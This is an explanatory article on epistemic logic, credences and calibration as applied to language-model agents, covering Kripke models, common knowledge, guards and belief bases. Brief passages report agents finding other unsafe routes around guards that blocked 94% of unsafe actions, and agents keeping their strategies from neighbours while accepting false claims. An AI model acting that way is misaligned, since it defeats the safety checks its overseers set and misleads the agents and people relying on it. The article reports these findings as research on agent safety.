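# What AI Agents Know and Believe: Epistemic Logic and the Interpretation of Stated Confidence

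## How logic represents knowledge and belief, and how a language model comes to state a confidence

Epistemic logic deals with reasoning about knowledge, and doxastic logic deals with reasoning about belief. Both add symbols for what an agent knows or believes to ordinary propositional logic, which has "not", "and" and "if ... then". The agent may be a person, a player in a game, a processor in a network or a computer program, such as an AI agent built on a language model (a neural network that generates text). AI agents write sentences like "I know that the file exists", "the tests probably passed" and "I am 90% sure". Epistemic logic gives exact conditions under which an idealised agent knows or believes something, and probability theory does the same for being 90% sure. Language models do not use these conditions to generate such sentences.

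Medieval logicians studied the link between knowledge and truth, and the English philosopher Ralph Strode set out a general system of rules for knowledge in 1387, according to the historian Ivan Boh (cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic*, 2019). The modern field began with a 1951 work by G. H. von Wright. In *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka gave the two concepts their now standard interpretation in terms of possible worlds. Computer scientists and economists took up the logic in the 1980s. In a distributed system, for example, each process sees only part of what is going on, and its designer has to work out what the process must know before it can safely act.

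### Knowing as ruling out

In the formal language, primitive propositions, written p, q and so on, stand for basic facts such as "the tests passed". If a is an agent, K_a p means that a knows that p, and B_a p means that a believes that p. The operators nest, so K_a K_b p means that a knows that b knows that p.

The meaning of a formula depends on where "not" and "or" appear relative to K_a. K_a p ∨ ¬K_a p ("a knows that p, or a does not know that p") is true of every agent. K_a p ∨ K_a ¬p means that a knows *whether* p. If p is "the tests passed", this second formula is false of an agent with no information about the tests, because the agent knows neither that they passed nor that they failed.

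Hintikka explained knowledge through the situations that an agent's information leaves open. In a 1969 passage reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Logic*, he held that attributing an attitude such as knowledge involves "a division of all possible worlds" into those that accord with the attitude and those that do not. *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995), a standard computer science textbook, illustrates the idea with someone walking through San Francisco on a sunny day who has no information about the weather in London. It is sunny in San Francisco in every world the walker considers possible, but in some of those worlds it is sunny in London and in others it is raining there. So the walker knows that it is sunny in San Francisco but does not know whether it is sunny in London. News from a reliable source would rule out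 some of these worlds, and the walker knows more as fewer worlds remain possible.

A Kripke model, which takes its name from the logician Saul Kripke, makes this precise. ("Model" here means a mathematical structure and has nothing to do with language models.) It has three parts:

- a non-empty set S of possible worlds;
- for each agent a, an accessibility relation R_a, where s R_a t means that in world s the agent a cannot rule out world t;
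- a valuation V, which fixes the primitive propositions that are true in each world.

The condition for knowledge is then:

K_a φ is true in world s if and only if φ is true in every world t such that s R_a t.

The Greek letter φ stands for any formula, including one that already contains a K. Belief has a condition of the same form but uses a separate relation, which picks out the worlds that fit what the agent believes. An agent considers φ possible when it does not know that φ is false, written ¬K_a ¬φ. This holds when φ is true in at least one accessible world.

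### A small model: the test log

Suppose two agents, A and B, are working on the same software. The latest tests passed, and A has read the log of that run but B has not. Let p be "the tests passed". Two possible worlds are enough to model this situation, one where p is true and one where p is false.

| World | p | Worlds A cannot rule out | Worlds B cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| w (the actual world) | true | w | w, v |
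| v | false | v | w, v |

In w, the only world open to A is w. Since p is true there, K_A p holds, which means A knows that the tests passed. B cannot rule out v, where p is false, so K_B p fails. B does not know that the tests failed either, because w, where p is true, is also open to B.

B does not know whether the tests passed, but B does know that A knows whether they passed. In w, A knows that p. In v, A would have read a log full of failures and would know that ¬p. The formula K_A p ∨ K_A ¬p is true in both of the worlds that B considers possible, so K_B(K_A p ∨ K_A ¬p) is true in w. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015) works through the same pattern with two people on their way to a job interview, each of whom knows only whether they themselves will arrive on time.

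The two-world model also makes K_A ¬K_B p true, meaning that A knows that B does not know p, although the story so far does not say this. If A is unsure whether B has opened the log, the model needs a third world, u, in which the tests passed and B has read the log too. A cannot tell w from u, and in u, B considers only u possible. In w, A still knows p and B still does not, but A no longer knows that B does not know p. The tests passed in both w and u, so the valuation does not distinguish these worlds, but they differ in what B knows. Checking any formula against a finite model is mechanical, and van Ditmarsch, Halpern and their co-authors give an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the size of the formula and of the model. Writing down the right worlds and relations is harder, and there may be many of them, since n independent propositions can require 2^n worlds.

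Communication lets agents discard worlds. If A sends B the message "the tests passed", and B reads it and has reason to trust it, B can discard v. B then knows that p, and also knows that A knows it. A cannot yet know that B knows, because B may not have read the message. A reply from B would let A know, but B could not tell whether A had read the reply. A telephone call would give them what logicians call common knowledge: both know that p, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

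We can represent false belief by changing only the arrows. Suppose the tests failed, so that v is the actual world, but B has been looking at an out-of-date dashboard that shows a pass. The only world that fits B's beliefs is w, so B_B p is true in v although p is false there. An agent cannot know something false, however, as long as the actual world is always among those the agent cannot rule out.

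### The axioms, and the systems S5 and KD45

That last condition corresponds to an axiom, and so do other conditions on the relation. The table lists the five most important axioms, with their traditional letter names in brackets. The letter K is used for both an axiom and an operator.

| Axiom | Formula | In words | Condition on the relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution (K) | K_a(φ → ψ) → (K_a φ → K_a ψ) | An agent that knows "if φ then ψ", and knows φ, knows ψ | None: true in every Kripke model |
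| Factivity (T) | K_a φ → φ | Whatever an agent knows is true | Reflexive: every world is accessible from itself |
| Consistency (D) | ¬B_a(φ ∧ ¬φ) | An agent does not believe a contradiction | Serial: from every world, at least one world is accessible |
| Positive introspection (4) | K_a φ → K_a K_a φ | An agent that knows φ knows that it knows φ | Transitive: if t is accessible from s, and u from t, then u is accessible from s |
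| Negative introspection (5) | ¬K_a φ → K_a ¬K_a φ | An agent that does not know φ knows that it does not | Euclidean: if t and u are both accessible from s, then u is accessible from t |

The standard system for knowledge, S5, consists of distribution, factivity and the two introspection axioms, though positive introspection follows from the other three. The standard system for belief, KD45, replaces K with B and factivity with consistency. Both systems also have two rules of inference. Modus ponens derives ψ from φ and φ → ψ, and necessitation derives K_a φ (or B_a φ) once φ has been proved. Distribution and necessitation together imply that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows, an unrealistic result called logical omniscience.

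The S5 axioms require R_a to be an equivalence relation, which divides the model into groups of worlds that the agent cannot tell apart. R_a is an equivalence relation whenever two worlds are accessible from each other exactly when the agent has the same information in both. The test-log model has such a relation. The version with the stale dashboard does not, because v is not accessible from itself, but it satisfies all the conditions for KD45.

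Logicians do not claim that real agents obey these axioms. Factivity has the widest support. When people say they knew something and then find it was false, we usually say they only believed it. Positive introspection is more doubtful. Van Ditmarsch, Halpern and their co-authors describe a pupil who cannot answer a question at first but works out the answer after asking some questions of his own. He apparently knew it without being aware that he did. The philosopher Timothy Williamson has also argued against the axiom, on the grounds that much knowledge rests on slightly inexact observation.

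Negative introspection is the most contested axiom. Someone who has never heard of Moore's paradox does not know what it is, and is hardly aware of not knowing. Hintikka rejected the axiom. He counted a world as an alternative to the agent's present one if the agent knows at least as much there as now. A world in which the agent has learned something more is then an alternative to the present world, but the present world is not an alternative to it, because the agent knows less here. The relation is therefore not symmetric, as negative introspection would require given factivity and positive introspection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts Hintikka's position closest to the weaker systems S4 and KD4, which leave negative introspection out. S5 and KD45, which include it, became standard through the work of Fagin, Halpern and many others on applications such as distributed computing,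 where it is reasonable to assume that an idealised agent has a complete overview of its own information.

When the two systems are combined with the principle that knowledge implies belief, K_a φ → B_a φ, which most logicians accept, an agent cannot mistakenly believe that it knows something. Frans Voorbraak pointed this out in 1993. Suppose an agent believes that it knows φ but does not know it. By negative introspection, it knows that it does not know φ, so it also believes that it does not know φ. These two beliefs contradict each other, which consistency forbids, so B_a K_a φ → K_a φ is a theorem of the combined logic. Adding the principle that an agent believes it knows whatever it believes, B_a φ → B_a K_a φ, makes knowledge and belief the same thing.

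That second result is bad enough that logicians drop one of the principles to avoid it. For example, in *Hypergraph Semantics for Doxastic Logics*, van Ditmarsch, Gomes and colleagues (2025) keep S5 for knowledge, KD45 for belief and the principle that knowledge implies belief, and add that agents know what they do and do not believe. They do not assume that agents who believe something also believe that they know it. Voorbraak's theorem still follows from their axioms. The theorem is odd when applied to people, who are often sincerely wrong in thinking that they know something, and nothing in the logic shows that a computer program satisfies the premises any better.

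### Degrees of belief

The operator B represents only whether an agent believes p. An agent that believes neither p nor its negation suspends judgement. Representing "90% sure" requires a credence, which is a degree of belief expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who is 90% sure that p has a credence of 0.9 in p. Bayesian epistemology, the theory of how credences should behave, rests on two norms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* presents for a finite set of possibilities.

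One norm is that an agent's credences at any given time should be non-negative and sum to 1 over all the possibilities, and the credence in a proposition should equal the sum of the credences in the possibilities where that proposition is true. The other norm, conditionalization, is that an agent who receives new evidence should set the credence of every possibility incompatible with the evidence to zero and scale up the rest by a common factor so that they sum to 1 again.

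Agent B, for example, has not read the log but knows that the project page has a status badge, which is usually accurate. B's credences are 0.72 that the tests passed and the badge is green, 0.08 that they passed and it is red, 0.04 that they failed and it is green, and 0.16 that they failed and it is red. B's credence that the tests passed is therefore 0.72 + 0.08 = 0.80. B then sees that the badge is green, so it sets its credences in the two red possibilities to zero and divides the two green ones by their sum, 0.76. B's new credence that the tests passed is 0.72/0.76, or about 0.95. B still does not *know* that they passed, because a world where the badge is green and the tests failed remains possible.

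Philosophers disagree about how credence relates to plain belief. One proposal is that an agent believes p when its credence in p exceeds some threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* surveys several mutually incompatible solutions.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a single number can adequately represent a degree of belief. A credence of 0.5 in heads seems natural both for a euro coin known to be fair and for an ancient coin about which nothing is known, though the evidence in the two cases is very different. Some philosophers therefore represent a state of belief by a set of probability functions. Every function in the set gives heads 0.5 for the fair coin, while the values for the ancient coin may range from 0 to 1. Defenders of the single number reply that the difference shows up in how stable the credence is, since a few spins can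 move it a long way for the ancient coin but will barely move it for the euro. If an agent says only "50%", its listener cannot tell which situation it is in.

### How a language model comes to write "I am 90% sure"

The procedure by which a language model generates text contains no Kripke model and no table of credences. Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, numerals or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The network takes as its input the sequence of tokens so far. For an AI agent this includes its instructions, the user's request, the contents of any file it has opened, and everything it has itself written up to that point. From this input the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

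probability of token i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is a setting called the temperature. A sampling routine then draws one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the end of the text. The network runs again on the lengthened text, and the process repeats until the routine draws a token that marks the end.

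Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. Suppose the text so far is "The tests passed. I am", and at T = 1 the only next tokens with appreciable probability are the numerals 90, 95 and 80, each of which would be followed by "% sure". With made-up probabilities for T = 1, the formula gives the following.

| Next token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
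| 95 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 80 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

As T approaches zero, the routine always selects 90. At T = 1, the same network with the same input produces "I am 80% sure" in about one run out of ten. Many systems also cut off the least likely tokens before drawing. The 0.50 in the table is the probability that the numeral 90 comes next in this text, not the 90% stated in the sentence or the probability that the tests passed.

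The probabilities come from training. In the first phase, developers adjust the network's internal weights so that it gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next in a vast collection of text, much of it written by people and full of their expressions of certainty and doubt. In later phases, they adjust the weights again to favour outputs that human raters or automatic checks score well. Both phases treat "I am 90% sure" like any other string of tokens. Many current models write long reasoning before they answer. This text becomes part of the input and can change which numeral follows, but it is also sampled one token at a time.

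A digital thermometer displays its sensor's reading, but the usual design of a language model has no corresponding part that measures certainty and passes the value on to the sentence. The model generates "I am 90% sure" and "I know that the tests passed" in the same way as "The meeting is on Tuesday". In the test-log model, A's reading of the log removed the world v. When a language-model agent reads the log, the text enters its input and may make "passed" much more probable than "failed". However, an agent that never opened the log can also generate "I know that the tests passed".

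The stated number may still carry information about whether the answer is correct. The network that computes the probabilities for "90" and "60" also computed those for "passed" and "failed", on much the same input, and the internal activity that makes a correct answer more likely may also make a high number more likely. Training could strengthen or weaken such a link, and whether a given model has one must be tested by experiment.

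### Calibration

A listener can check stated confidences against the facts without settling what produces them. An agent is calibrated if, among the claims it makes with a given confidence, the share that are true equals that confidence. Suppose an agent answers 100 questions saying "I am 90% sure" and another 100 saying "I am 60% sure". It is calibrated on these questions if 90 of the first hundred answers and 60 of the second hundred are right. If only 75 of the answers given at 90% are right, it is overconfident at that level by 15 percentage points. Calibration is a property of a collection of claims, so a single wrong answer at 90% does not show bad calibration. A calibrated agent gets one in ten such answers wrong.

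Good calibration is also easier to achieve than it sounds. In the calibrated case, the agent gets 150 of the 200 questions right, or 75%. A program that attached "I am 75% sure" to each of the same answers would also be perfectly calibrated, but its numbers would not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. No one would say the program had a credence of 0.75 in each answer, because it would only be printing a label.

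Suppose an agent built on a language model writes "I am 90% sure that the tests passed". If the sentence expresses a credence, the agent assigns probability 0.9 to the worlds in which the tests passed and 0.1 to those in which they failed. It therefore cannot rule out failure, so it does not know that the tests passed, even if they did. Whether it believes that they passed depends on how belief relates to credence. But the sampling procedure would have produced a numeral even if the agent had no credence to express, so we still need to explain what connects the sentence to K, to B or to a credence.

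## Knowledge as something a designer ascribes to an agent

Network designers often say that machines know things, without supposing that the machines have minds. A designer may reason that a sender knows a packet arrived once it receives an acknowledgement, so it can delete its copy and send the next one. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, turned this informal talk into a definition, which they developed further with Ronald Fagin and Moshe Vardi. On their account, the designer ascribes knowledge to a component from outside by working out which situations are compatible with the component's information. They expected different applications to need different definitions.

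### Interpreted systems

*Common knowledge revisited* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) sets out the formal apparatus, called an interpreted system. At each moment, each agent has a local state, which contains the information available to it. An environment state records everything else that matters, and the global state combines it with all the local states. A run is one possible complete history, which assigns a global state to each time 0, 1, 2 and so on. The system is the set of all possible runs, and a point (r, m) is run r at time m. A valuation fixes which primitive propositions are true in each global state.

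If r_a(m) is agent a's local state at the point (r, m), the definition of knowledge is:

K_a φ is true at (r, m) if and only if φ is true at every point (r′, m′) of the system such that r′_a(m′) = r_a(m).

An interpreted system is thus a Kripke model whose possible worlds are points. Having the same local state is an equivalence relation, so K_a satisfies the S5 axioms. The way the system works determines which worlds each agent cannot rule out, whereas we had to stipulate them in the two-world model of the test log.

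Suppose agent A reads the word PASS in the log. If the test program writes PASS only when the tests have passed, they passed at every point where A has this local state, so A knows that they passed. But suppose the test program sometimes crashes and leaves yesterday's log in place. The system now also has runs in which A reads PASS although today's tests failed, so A does not know that they passed. A's local state is the same in both cases. An engineer could give A this knowledge without changing A, by making the test program erase the old log before it starts.

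As Halpern and Moses point out, an agent can know a fact in this sense without being aware of it or computing anything. Even a component that never changes its state knows every fact that is true at all points of the system.

The same method yields degrees of belief if the designer also assigns probabilities to the runs. The credence that the designer ascribes to A is then the probability that the tests passed, given A's local state. The designer may ascribe a credence of 0.95 to A even when A writes "I am 60% sure", because the definition does not connect the ascribed credence to A's output.

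### The local state of a language-model agent

An agent built on a language model is a program that repeatedly sends text to the model and acts on the model's output. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) calls the model's input at each step its context. The context includes descriptions of the agent's tools and cannot exceed a fixed length, the context window. Many agents also store text outside the context. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a common design in which the context serves as main memory and an external store serves as an archive. The software copies material from the archive into the context when needed.

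A designer can take an agent's local state to be its context alone, its context plus its stored memory, or the full history of what it has received and sent, and this choice affects what the agent knows. Suppose an agent fixed two errors this morning, and its software has since replaced the transcript in its context with the summary "fixed two errors". Other errors could have led to the same summary, so if the local state is the context alone, the agent no longer knows which errors it fixed. If the local state includes stored memory that still holds the transcript, the agent does know, even if it never retrieves the transcript.

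The context alone is usually the better choice for predicting what the agent will do next. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) even treats knowledge outside the context as practically nonexistent for the agent. Halpern and Moses recommend using the complete history to prove that an agent cannot do something, since an agent that cannot do it with all the information it ever received cannot do it with less.

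Agents that share data often know less than their contexts suggest. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) describes a constructed case in which an agent reads "trip date = 14 June" and spends several seconds drafting a flight booking. Meanwhile the user, through another agent, changes the date to 21 June, and the first agent books the wrong flight. While drafting, the first agent knew that the date had been 14 June when it read the record. It did not know that the date was still 14 June, because its local state was the same whether or not the user had changed the record. One remedy is to lock the record until the booking is complete. This removes the runs in which the date changes during drafting, so the same context is then enough for the agent to know the current date.

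Sampling can produce the sentence "I know that the tests passed" even after the agent has read a log full of failures, unless the software cuts off unlikely tokens. A reader who sees only the sentence therefore does not know that the tests passed, or that the agent knows they did. The sentence would guarantee both only if another part of the software blocked it whenever the agent's local state was compatible with the tests having failed.

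### Common knowledge over an unreliable channel

Groups of agents can have knowledge too. For a group G, E_G φ means that everyone in G knows φ, and E_G E_G φ means that everyone in G knows that everyone in G knows φ. E_G^k φ applies the operator k times. Common knowledge, C_G φ, holds when E_G^k φ is true for every k ≥ 1. Equivalently, φ is true at every point reachable from the current one in one or more steps, where each step leads to a point that some member of G cannot tell apart from the previous one.

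The coordinated attack problem shows why common knowledge matters. In Jim Gray's 1978 version, two generals win if they attack together and lose if either attacks alone, and they can communicate only by messengers who may be captured. According to *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026), the problem was the first in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable.

The same problem arises for two software agents. Suppose A runs a website and B runs its database. Both must switch to a new data format at the same moment, because the site fails if only one switches. Neither will switch unless it is certain that the other will. Any message between them may be lost. Let p be "A has proposed switching at noon".

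| Message that arrives | Now true | Still false |
|---|---|---|
| A's proposal reaches B | K_B p | K_A K_B p |
| B's acknowledgement reaches A | K_A K_B p | K_B K_A K_B p |
| A's acknowledgement of that reaches B | K_B K_A K_B p | K_A K_B K_A K_B p |

Each message that arrives adds one level of "knows that". The sender of the latest message cannot tell whether it arrived, as with the message about the tests, so the next level is always missing. Common knowledge requires every level, so no finite number of acknowledgements produces it.

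A different protocol would not help. Suppose that a protocol fixes what each agent does on the basis of its history and clock, that neither agent switches if no message arrives, and that neither ever switches alone. If the agents switch in any run, take such a run in which the fewest messages arrive beforehand. At least one message must arrive, since neither agent switches without one. Consider a run that is the same up to the last of these messages, except that this message is lost and nothing gets through afterwards. The sender of the lost message has the same local state as before, so it still switches, and the other agent must switch too. But fewer messages arrived in this run, which contradicts the choice of the original one. The agents therefore never switch.

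Halpern and Moses derive this from two more general theorems. Whenever the agents act under a correct protocol, it is common knowledge that they are acting. Messages cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have become so without them, if communication is not guaranteed. Facts can still become common knowledge by other means. If both agents have access to the same clock, then at five o'clock it is common knowledge that it is five o'clock.

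Common knowledge can be unattainable even when every message is certain to arrive. Fagin and colleagues consider a channel that delivers each message within a time ε, where the message does not say when it was sent. The sender must wait ε to be sure that the receiver knows, and each further level of "knows that the other knows" takes another ε, so common knowledge is never reached, even if ε is a nanosecond. If both agents share a clock and the message states its sending time m, the fact that it was sent becomes common knowledge at time m + ε. In a system with finitely many local states, common knowledge is equivalent to E^k (k nested levels of "everyone knows") for some large enough k, and that level is unattainable too, so the difficulty does not come from the infinite definition of common knowledge.

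In practice, designers usually accept weaker coordination, such as agents that act within a fixed time of each other. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) instead redefines common knowledge so that agents can have it in some changing situations where the traditional definition excludes it.

Arguments that messages can produce knowledge need extra support when the agents are language models. The levels in the table assume that each agent knows how the other will respond to a message. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025) proves that when two agents must agree on a value, an agent's choice can become common knowledge only if its strategy already is. Language-model agents often fail to share their strategies. In the tests reported in *AgentsNet* (2025), some agents settled on a strategy in their own reasoning and followed it without telling their neighbours. Agents also generally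 accepted what neighbours told them, including false claims about the shape of the network. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that even when messages arrive, their meaning may drift from round to round.

### Checking a design against an epistemic specification

Designers can use the definition of knowledge to check systems automatically. In temporal-epistemic model checking, the designer describes a system as a set of states and transitions and writes a requirement in a language with operators for time and knowledge. The rule about deleting packets becomes G(delete → K_S delivered), where G means "at every time" and S is the sender. A program then checks whether the formula holds in every run. MCMAS, which Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi described in 2017, is an open-source tool that does this.

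Recent work extends the method to new requirements. *Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past* (2026) studies the computational complexity of model checking when formulas can also state time limits and refer to the past. *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (2025) expresses several notions of explainability in a logic of knowledge, time and "what if" statements, and outlines a checking algorithm for finite systems. In *Logic-Driven Semantic Communication for Resilient Multi-Agent Systems*, Alshammari and Bennis (2026) define the resilience of a network of devices partly by whether its agents regain accurate beliefs within a set time after a disturbance and then keep them for a set time. They prove that checking a finite number of steps is enough to verify this. Each agent maintains a Kripke model of its environment, so the logic describes a data structure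 the agent uses.

A positive result from a model checker shows that the formal description has the property being checked, but the description may not match the real system. A complete description of a language-model agent is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 100,000 tokens allow about 10^500,000 possible full contexts. Designers can instead verify the ordinary software around the language model and assume that the model may output anything.

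The requirement must also mean what its author intended. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) review 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and identify this as the main bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from English into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

### A guard that checks what an agent knows

Nasiri, Arvenaghi and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, propose combining a language model with an explicit record of what each agent knows. The language model proposes an action, and a separate program, the guard, permits it only if the record satisfies a stated condition. Their formal results concern "gossip", a standard setting in which each agent starts with one secret and two agents exchange all the secrets they have whenever one calls the other.

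Suppose the model proposes a call between a and b on the condition that a does not yet know b's secret. The guard permits the call, and the record then shows that both agents know both secrets. If the model proposes the same call again, the guard refuses it.

In this setting the possible worlds are histories of calls. A history is compatible with agent a's view if a would have made the same observations in it. Each agent gives every history a positive weight representing how likely it considers that history. The probability that a assigns to φ is the total weight of the compatible histories in which φ is true, divided by the total weight of all compatible histories. Agent a knows φ exactly when this probability is 1.

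The central theorem is that the weights never affect what an agent knows. Every compatible history has positive weight, so if φ is false in even one of them, the probability of φ is below 1. The agent therefore knows φ exactly when φ is true in every compatible history, as in an ordinary Kripke model. Suppose an agent is highly confident that b has a certain secret, giving 0.999 of the weight to histories in which b has it. A guard that requires the agent to know this will block the action, and will still block it if the figure rises to 0.999999. The theorem does not cover updates that reduce a weight to zero, as conditionalization does.

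Nasiri and colleagues also prove that a computer can always decide whether to permit a call when the call's condition applies K only to plain facts. This result doesn't cover conditions such as K_a K_b p, which the coordinated attack problem requires. Another theorem bounds the expected number of proposals needed to reach a goal. The bound is n/ε if the goal is at most n steps of progress away, no permitted action undoes progress, and the model proposes a useful action with probability at least ε each time. With n = 6 and ε = 0.2, the expected number is at most 30.

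These results apply only to calls. The model doesn't yet give ordinary messages and announcements a formal meaning, and the researchers are still testing an implementation. The results also don't show how a guard affects whole tasks. In one study that Dantas and colleagues review, guards blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes.

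### Whether a tool gives a claim warrant

A guard can be no more reliable than the record it consults, and much of an agent's record comes from tools. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, argue that common agent software treats tool results as observations even when they are guesses. They define a claim's warrant as the chain that connects it to observations through accepted rules of inference. Semantic laundering occurs when a system treats a weakly warranted claim as strongly warranted after it passes through a trusted interface, although no new observation or validated rule has been added.

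In the main example, an agent uses a tool named "risk expert", which only passes the question to a second language model. The second model returns "High risk". The software stores this output as a tool result, in the same form as a database record, and the agent bases its recommendation on it.

Their theorem has three assumptions:

- The software treats the outputs of agents and tools as the same type of proposition.
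- It accepts every tool result as an observation, whatever kind of tool produced it.
- It gives each proposition a status, such as "may be asserted", and propositions generated by a language model can influence that status.

The agent's model generates a claim, and the tool's model generates a comment on it. The software accepts the comment as an observation, which then helps determine the status of the claim. Romanchuk and Bondar regard this as circular because one generated proposition is used to justify another. A better model in the tool would not change this. They propose labelling each tool as an observer (such as a sensor or database query), a computation on observations (such as sorting) or a generator, and never counting a generator's output as an observation.

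The argument is purely deductive and depends heavily on the definition of warrant. Suppose the tool's model answers "High risk" for 80% of risky tasks and 20% of safe ones. This answer doesn't let the agent know that the task is risky, because the task could still be safe, but it should raise the agent's credence from 0.5 to 0.8. Romanchuk and Bondar's conclusion is therefore convincing for knowledge but too strong for degrees of belief. The credence should rise less if the two models tend to make the same mistakes. *Epi-Logic* (2026), a proposed system for supervising agents, requires at least one source of evidence that the agent neither produces nor relays, on the grounds that internal discussion alone cannot reliably correct a shared error.

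Labelling a tool as an observer does not guarantee knowledge either. The travel agent read the date from a real database, but the date was no longer correct by the time the booking went through.

### Logical omniscience

The main objection to defining knowledge by possible worlds is that it makes every agent a perfect reasoner. Suppose that a knows φ and that ψ follows logically from φ. Then:

1. φ → ψ is provable, because ψ follows from φ.
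2. K_a(φ → ψ), by the rule of necessitation.
3. K_a(φ → ψ) → (K_a φ → K_a ψ), by the distribution axiom.
4. K_a φ → K_a ψ, from steps 2 and 3.
5. K_a ψ, from step 4 and the assumption that a knows φ.

The agent also knows every truth of logic, and every mathematical truth if the system contains only points where mathematics holds. In such a system, an agent knows that 8,051 = 83 × 97 even if it cannot multiply, and it knows the prime factors of any thousand-digit number. Both the rule and the axiom hold in every Kripke model, so avoiding this result requires changing the definition of knowledge.

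Halpern and Moses can accept the result for some purposes, because if even a perfect reasoner with the agent's information could not coordinate an attack, the agent cannot either. But they acknowledge that a definition meant to match what processors can do must often take computing power into account. Answering a question also takes computing power, so we cannot predict whether a language model will give the factors of a number from the fact that it "knows" them in the ascribed sense.

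### Explicit knowledge as implicit knowledge plus awareness

Fagin and Halpern proposed a well-known reply in 1988. They kept the possible-worlds definition but treated it as a definition of implicit knowledge, written I. They then added an operator A for awareness, where A φ means roughly that the agent can bring φ to mind, whether or not it thinks φ true. Explicit knowledge, E, requires both:

E φ ↔ I φ ∧ A φ

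(This E is not the "everyone knows" operator.) Now an agent that has never considered a theorem lacks explicit knowledge of it, even if the theorem follows from what the agent knows. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (Kubyshkina and Petrolo, 2026) uses a related condition, under which an agent who does not grasp a proposition's topic counts as ignorant of the proposition.

In *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability*, Kubono and Tojo (2025) object that, under the definition, agents still know conclusions they cannot reach. They imagine two students answering the geometry exam question "Is angle x 30 degrees?" The proof uses the fact that an exterior angle of a triangle equals the sum of the two opposite interior angles. Both students have learned this, but only one has it in mind during the exam, so the other cannot complete the proof.

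On Fagin and Halpern's definition, both students explicitly know the answer. Each implicitly knows all the facts in the proof, so each implicitly knows that x is 30 degrees. Each is also aware of that proposition, because the exam asks about it. In general, the following formula is valid:

(I φ ∧ I(φ → ψ)) → (A ψ → E ψ)

It requires awareness of the conclusion but not of the premises.

Kubono and Tojo solve this by treating two worlds as indistinguishable to an agent if they agree on every basic proposition the agent is aware of. The second student is unaware of an intermediate step in the proof, so she cannot tell the actual world from one in which that step is false. In that world, her information does not rule out a further world in which x is not 30 degrees. An agent explicitly knows something only if it is true in every world reached by combining the two kinds of uncertainty, so she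 does not explicitly know the answer. The first student is aware of the step and explicitly knows the answer. Under this definition, explicit knowledge implies both implicit knowledge and awareness, but having both does not imply explicit knowledge.

The criticism applies to language-model agents if we treat them as aware of whatever is in their context, including any question we ask. Under Fagin and Halpern's definition, asking "Is 8,051 equal to 83 × 97?" would then give the agent explicit knowledge that it is. Kubono and Tojo's definition avoids this when the agent has overlooked a relevant fact, but not when it has noticed them all and fails to draw the conclusion. They set aside, for example, the case of a chess player who knows the rules but misses a checkmate.

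### Explicit belief as membership of a stored set

Lorini (2018), in *Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases*, starts from what an agent has stored instead of from possible worlds. Each agent i has a belief base B_i, a set of formulas, and explicitly believes exactly the formulas in it. The agent's alternatives are the situations where every formula in B_i is true and which fit the agents' common ground, or what they all take for granted. The agent implicitly believes every formula that is true in all of these alternatives.

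Suppose that p is "the tests passed" and q is "the release can go ahead", and that the common ground includes p → q. Agent 1's base contains p and "agent 2 explicitly believes p". Agent 2's base contains only p. Since p is true in every alternative for agent 1, q is too. Agent 1 therefore believes q implicitly, but not explicitly, because q is not in its base. Agent 1 also implicitly believes that agent 2 implicitly believes q, because agent 2's base contains p in all of agent 1's alternatives.

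Explicit belief is free of logical omniscience, because a base can contain p and p → q without containing q. Implicit belief is still closed under logical consequence, but it describes only what follows from the stored formulas. The base and the common ground determine the alternatives, which no longer have to be stipulated separately. This is a theory of belief rather than knowledge, because the formulas in a base can be false.

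The memory file of a language-model agent resembles a belief base. It contains sentences, and a program can check whether a given sentence is there. But the language model may ignore or misread a stored sentence, and the file may contain contradictions, such as both "the trip is on 14 June" and "the trip is on 21 June". If it is common ground that the trip has only one date, no situation satisfies both sentences, and the agent implicitly believes everything. Lorini avoids this by considering only consistent bases, but a file that several programs write to may not stay consistent.

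### Whether a model's weights can play either role

Much of the information a language model can provide is in neither its context nor its memory file. A model can answer that Canberra is the capital of Australia without being given a document, so its weights must somehow account for the answer. *Knowledge Activation*'s remark about knowledge outside the context therefore fits an organisation's private information better than general facts.

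In a system that describes one deployed model, including the weights in the agent's local state does not change what the agent knows. The weights are the same at every point, so they never help the agent distinguish one point from another. If Canberra is Australia's capital in every run, the agent knows this whatever its weights are, even if the network is untrained.

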